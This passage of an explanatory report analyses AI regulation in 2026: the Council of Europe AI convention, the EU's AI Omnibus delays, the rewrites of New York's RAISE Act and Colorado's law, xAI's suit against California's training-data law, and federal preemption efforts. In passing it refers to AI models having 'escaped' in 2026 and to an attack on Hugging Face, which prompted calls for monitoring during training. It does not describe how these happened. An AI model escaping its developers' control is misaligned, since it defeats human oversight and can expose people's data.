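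Two parties can therefore comply with the same treaty in very different ways, as the negotiators intended. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed this flexibility, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. But a party that relies on "other appropriate measures" must still have actual measures in place. The treaty does not settle whether a government that declared it would rely on companies' voluntary pledges would meet this requirement.

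In the explanatory report they prepared alongside the convention, the drafters lean towards wider coverage of companies. They expect parties that do not apply the main chapters to companies to develop their approach over time. Like a recital in an EU law, the report cannot add a duty, so a government would not break the treaty by never developing its approach.

The convention also has a research exemption that bears on the EU's dispute over escaped models. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack that exposes personal data could well meet that condition. EU courts interpret EU legislation, where possible, consistently with treaties that bind the EU, so the Commission could one day cite this clause to support a narrow reading of the AI Act's exemption.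 OpenAI and Anthropic would point out that the EU's declaration mentions companies that place systems on the market, make them available or use them, but not companies that develop them.

No court is assigned to interpret the convention. Parties must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and then periodically. The conference can recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot penalise anyone. If all the parties accepted a recommendation, it could count as a later agreement under the Vienna Convention's rules. Companies and campaigners may be heard at the conference, though only governments are members.

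None of this has started, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified. The other parties made a concession on private companies largely to keep it in the negotiations, and that concession will remain even if it never ratifies.

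## Amendments, delays and legal challenges after adoption

Legislators can also openly change a negotiated rule by voting on it again. The EU, New York and Colorado did this in 2026, and most of the rules they changed had not yet taken effect. Opponents of other rules have tried to remove them through the courts or the federal government.

### The EU's AI Omnibus

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. The recitals of the Omnibus's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities.

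| Subject | Original rule | Rule after the Omnibus | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | Applies from August 2026 | Applies from December 2027 | Commission, then Parliament and Council |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Applies from August 2027 | Applies from August 2028 | Commission, then Parliament and Council |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements that the Commission must add by August 2028 | Parliament, the German chancellor, Siemens and ASML |
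| AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Parliament in particular |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | Applies from August 2026 | Applies from December 2026 | Commission, which had proposed February 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level | Commission, citing the burden on smaller firms |

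Parliament and the Council hardly argued about the delay itself. According to longform.social, the Council proposed the new dates on 13 March, and Parliament adopted the same ones on 26 March by 569 votes to 45.

For some systems, though, the delay could become a permanent exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt indefinitely, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from launch. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

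The hardest bargaining was over products. An annex to the Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but they apply to products covered by Section B only once the product's own safety law incorporates them. Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised company leaders that he would try to exempt industrial AI where possible. But on 23 April the member states rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026).

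IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that talks then broke down at about two in the morning. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the original Act, warned that moving every law would split it into "twelve separate compliance logics". The deal of 7 May moved only machinery. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that negotiators also considered medical devices and toys but left them out. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimated in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, but complained that medical device makers had got nothing.

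For the remaining products in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product's own law gives equal or better protection. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Bracy that such decisions "could undermine current safeguards". The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months. These limits constrain the Commission, but someone will still have to interpret what "equivalent" protection means.

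The new ban followed an outcry over sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Companies may not market a system whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not market a system that foreseeably produces either unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, calls the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's mandate. Campaigners had objected in 2025 that the Code of Practice treated such material as a voluntary matter, and the ban gave them a firmer rule on this point than the one they had lost.

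Parliament and the Council also kept part of an earlier compromise, under which a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk if it documents its assessment and registers the system in a public database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, which would have kept the exemption but left the public unable to see which companies used it. The final text keeps the requirement but no longer makes providers publish a short summary of their reasons. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but the public can see only which exemption a company claims.

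### Whether the Omnibus was a fair exchange

Parliament and the Council, which made the 2023 agreement, both consented to the changes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that 423 members of Parliament voted for the final text in June, 57 against, and 174 abstained. Most Socialists and Greens voted for it, as did nearly all members of the centre-right European People's Party. Of the 41 members of the Left group who voted, 31 opposed it, while the groups furthest to the right mostly abstained.

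The exchange was uneven, however. Job applicants and others assessed by high-risk systems must wait 16 months longer for protection, and the new ban mostly helps different people. Companies kept what they had won in 2023, including the research exemption. Consumer groups and trade unions had no vote. Still, the realistic alternative was poor, because the rules would have started with no cited standards and with some national authorities not yet in place. That is a good reason for the delay, but it does not explain the weaker duty on staff knowledge or the treatment of machinery, which industry won because legislators had reopened the text.

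Both BEUC and the technology industry association CCIA criticised the result. CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum". Their complaints suggest that neither got what it had asked for, though they do not show that the deal was balanced.

Some of the drafting was hurried. Under one new paragraph, AI used only for tasks such as assisting users or optimising performance is not a safety component, a label that can make a system high-risk. Under the next, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if the previous paragraph would exclude it. Most disputes will therefore depend on whether a failure would be dangerous, as they would have under the old definition, so industry may have gained little.

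The legislators also tried to resolve the leftover references to "approved" codes of practice. A recital states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which supports the sensible reading of "approved". But the recital cites Article 54(2), on providers' representatives in the EU, where the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2), on systemic risk. A court would probably correct the error.

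### New York's and Colorado's rewritten laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version became law in March 2026.

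Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 despite doubts and asked for revisions. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describe how each state changed the clause that sets its law's scope.

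| Law | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act: developers with the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Colorado's AI law: tools the law covers | An AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision" | Automated technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a "consequential decision" |

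New York's new test would exclude a heavily funded start-up that trains very large models but sells little, which the old test would have covered. The bill as passed also barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much like the rule in California's vetoed SB 1047. California's SB 53, which New York's lawmakers largely copied, has no such rule.

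According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated to keep several of its provisions, including a requirement that New York developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill's supporters made substantial concessions, but these did not undo a settled compromise, because the bill still needed Hochul's signature.

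The Colorado change is harder to defend. Under the 2024 law, anything an AI system produced was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, if it helped to make the decision and could change its outcome. The new law's term, "materially influence", requires the tool to play a meaningful role, according to the National Law Review. An employer could argue that the new law does not cover a score its managers merely glance at, even though the score could change the result.

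The rewrite also removed the duty to carry out impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In their place it relies on notices, explanations after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct data and human review. The 2024 law already had versions of all four, and it left enforcement to the attorney general, which protected companies from private lawsuits. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, reports that consumers still cannot sue. The rewrite therefore kept this protection for companies but removed the main duty that had accompanied it.

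Supporters of the old law helped change it. A bipartisan committee recommended the new approach, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the rewrite took several years of negotiation. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The old law also faced a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, so its supporters could not count on keeping it if they refused to negotiate.

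### Proposals for stronger rules in California

After the escapes of 2026, SB 53 came under pressure to become stricter instead. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to add duties to monitor models during training and evaluation. Amending the compromise with the consent of a company bound by it is easier to justify than reading the same duty into the current text. But OpenAI's rivals might not agree, and large companies can often afford monitoring more easily than small ones.

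California's legislative session ended in August. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. The state's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only on those that decide which models and developers the law covers, not on the definition of a critical safety incident.

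California's voters can also pass laws directly. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had drafted rival ballot measures on children and chatbots, and in January 2026 they agreed on a joint one. Sponsors can withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot in exchange for a bill they like, as a privacy campaigner did in 2018 when the Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. The choice of route affects how long the compromise would last, because the Legislature can amend its own statutes but needs voters' approval to amend one they passed, unless the measure allows it.

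### xAI's suit against the training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

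According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that disclosure takes its property by destroying the value of its trade secrets, and that the law is too vague.

On 5 March 2026 a federal district court in California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The court accepted that xAI could sue, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But it found that xAI had not shown that the law would force it to reveal any particular trade secret. The judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

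xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on 22 July. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

The case may depend on the term "high-level," which limits what companies must disclose. A summary that names only broad types of data would reveal few secrets. If the state or the courts accept such summaries, the law is much more likely to survive, but authors and researchers will learn less from the disclosures. If the state demands more detail, xAI's claim becomes stronger. A constitutional challenge can therefore weaken a rule even if it fails, because it gives the state a reason to interpret the rule narrowly.

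A free speech victory for xAI would have wider effects because SB 53 and the RAISE Act also rely mainly on compulsory publication. Companies accepted SB 53 as an alternative to a safety standard set by the state. If a court then struck down SB 53's publication requirements, the law's supporters would have given up that standard for very little in return.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

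The federal government can override state rules without the agreement of the people who negotiated them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported it, according to EPIC, while 40 attorneys general opposed it. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

President Trump issued an executive order to limit state AI regulation in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one instructed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and it singled out Colorado's. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

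The best argument for a federal override of state AI laws is that developers sell the same models everywhere, and complying with fifty sets of rules could cost more than the added safety is worth. New York copied most of California's law, which weakens that argument for frontier models because it shows that states can reduce the differences themselves. The argument remains stronger for laws like Colorado's, since states disagree more about discrimination by automated systems. An override that did not replace the state laws would release companies from duties they had accepted and give the other side of the negotiation nothing equivalent.

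### Amendment compared with reinterpretation

Amending a rule reflects the parties' consent better than reinterpreting it does, but how much better depends on what happens if they don't agree. In the EU, the old high-risk rules would have taken effect, so anyone who wanted a delay needed votes in both the Parliament and the Council. In New York, the governor could have vetoed the bill, so its sponsor had to give up much of it. When a regulator adopts a new reading of a rule, the parties have less influence unless they can persuade a court.

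Amendments to the AI Act are easier for the public to see than the AI Office's interpretations of it. Anyone can compare the old and new articles and look up how each member of Parliament voted, although negotiators settled the Omnibus behind closed doors in a nine-hour session. The AI Office's requests for information are not public, so companies may learn how it interprets the rules long before campaigners do. A company that disagrees with an interpretation can challenge a decision based on it, but campaigners have little to challenge if they never hear of the interpretation.

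Reinterpreting a rule is usually faster than amending it. Less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission publicly claimed it could enforce the Act from the testing phase. The Omnibus took about eight months, even with a deadline that both institutions wanted to avoid, and Colorado's rewrite took two years. An amendment may also fail because one of the bodies that must agree prefers the current reading. And once legislators reopen a text, they can change parts that had caused no difficulty, as they did with machinery.

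When a new danger appears, it may therefore be best for the regulator to interpret the existing rules provisionally and for legislators to amend them afterward. The regulator can act at once, and legislators can then confirm or reject what it did. This works only if the regulator publishes its interpretation and legislators take it up.

Neither a regulator's interpretation nor an amendment is easy to reverse. A court can overturn a regulator's interpretation, and when the Court of Justice interprets a rule, its reading normally applies from the date the rule took effect. Legislators can repeal an amendment, but usually only for the future. If the EU decided in 2028 that the delay had been a mistake, it would still have to choose whether to withdraw the exemption from systems that companies had launched while relying on it.
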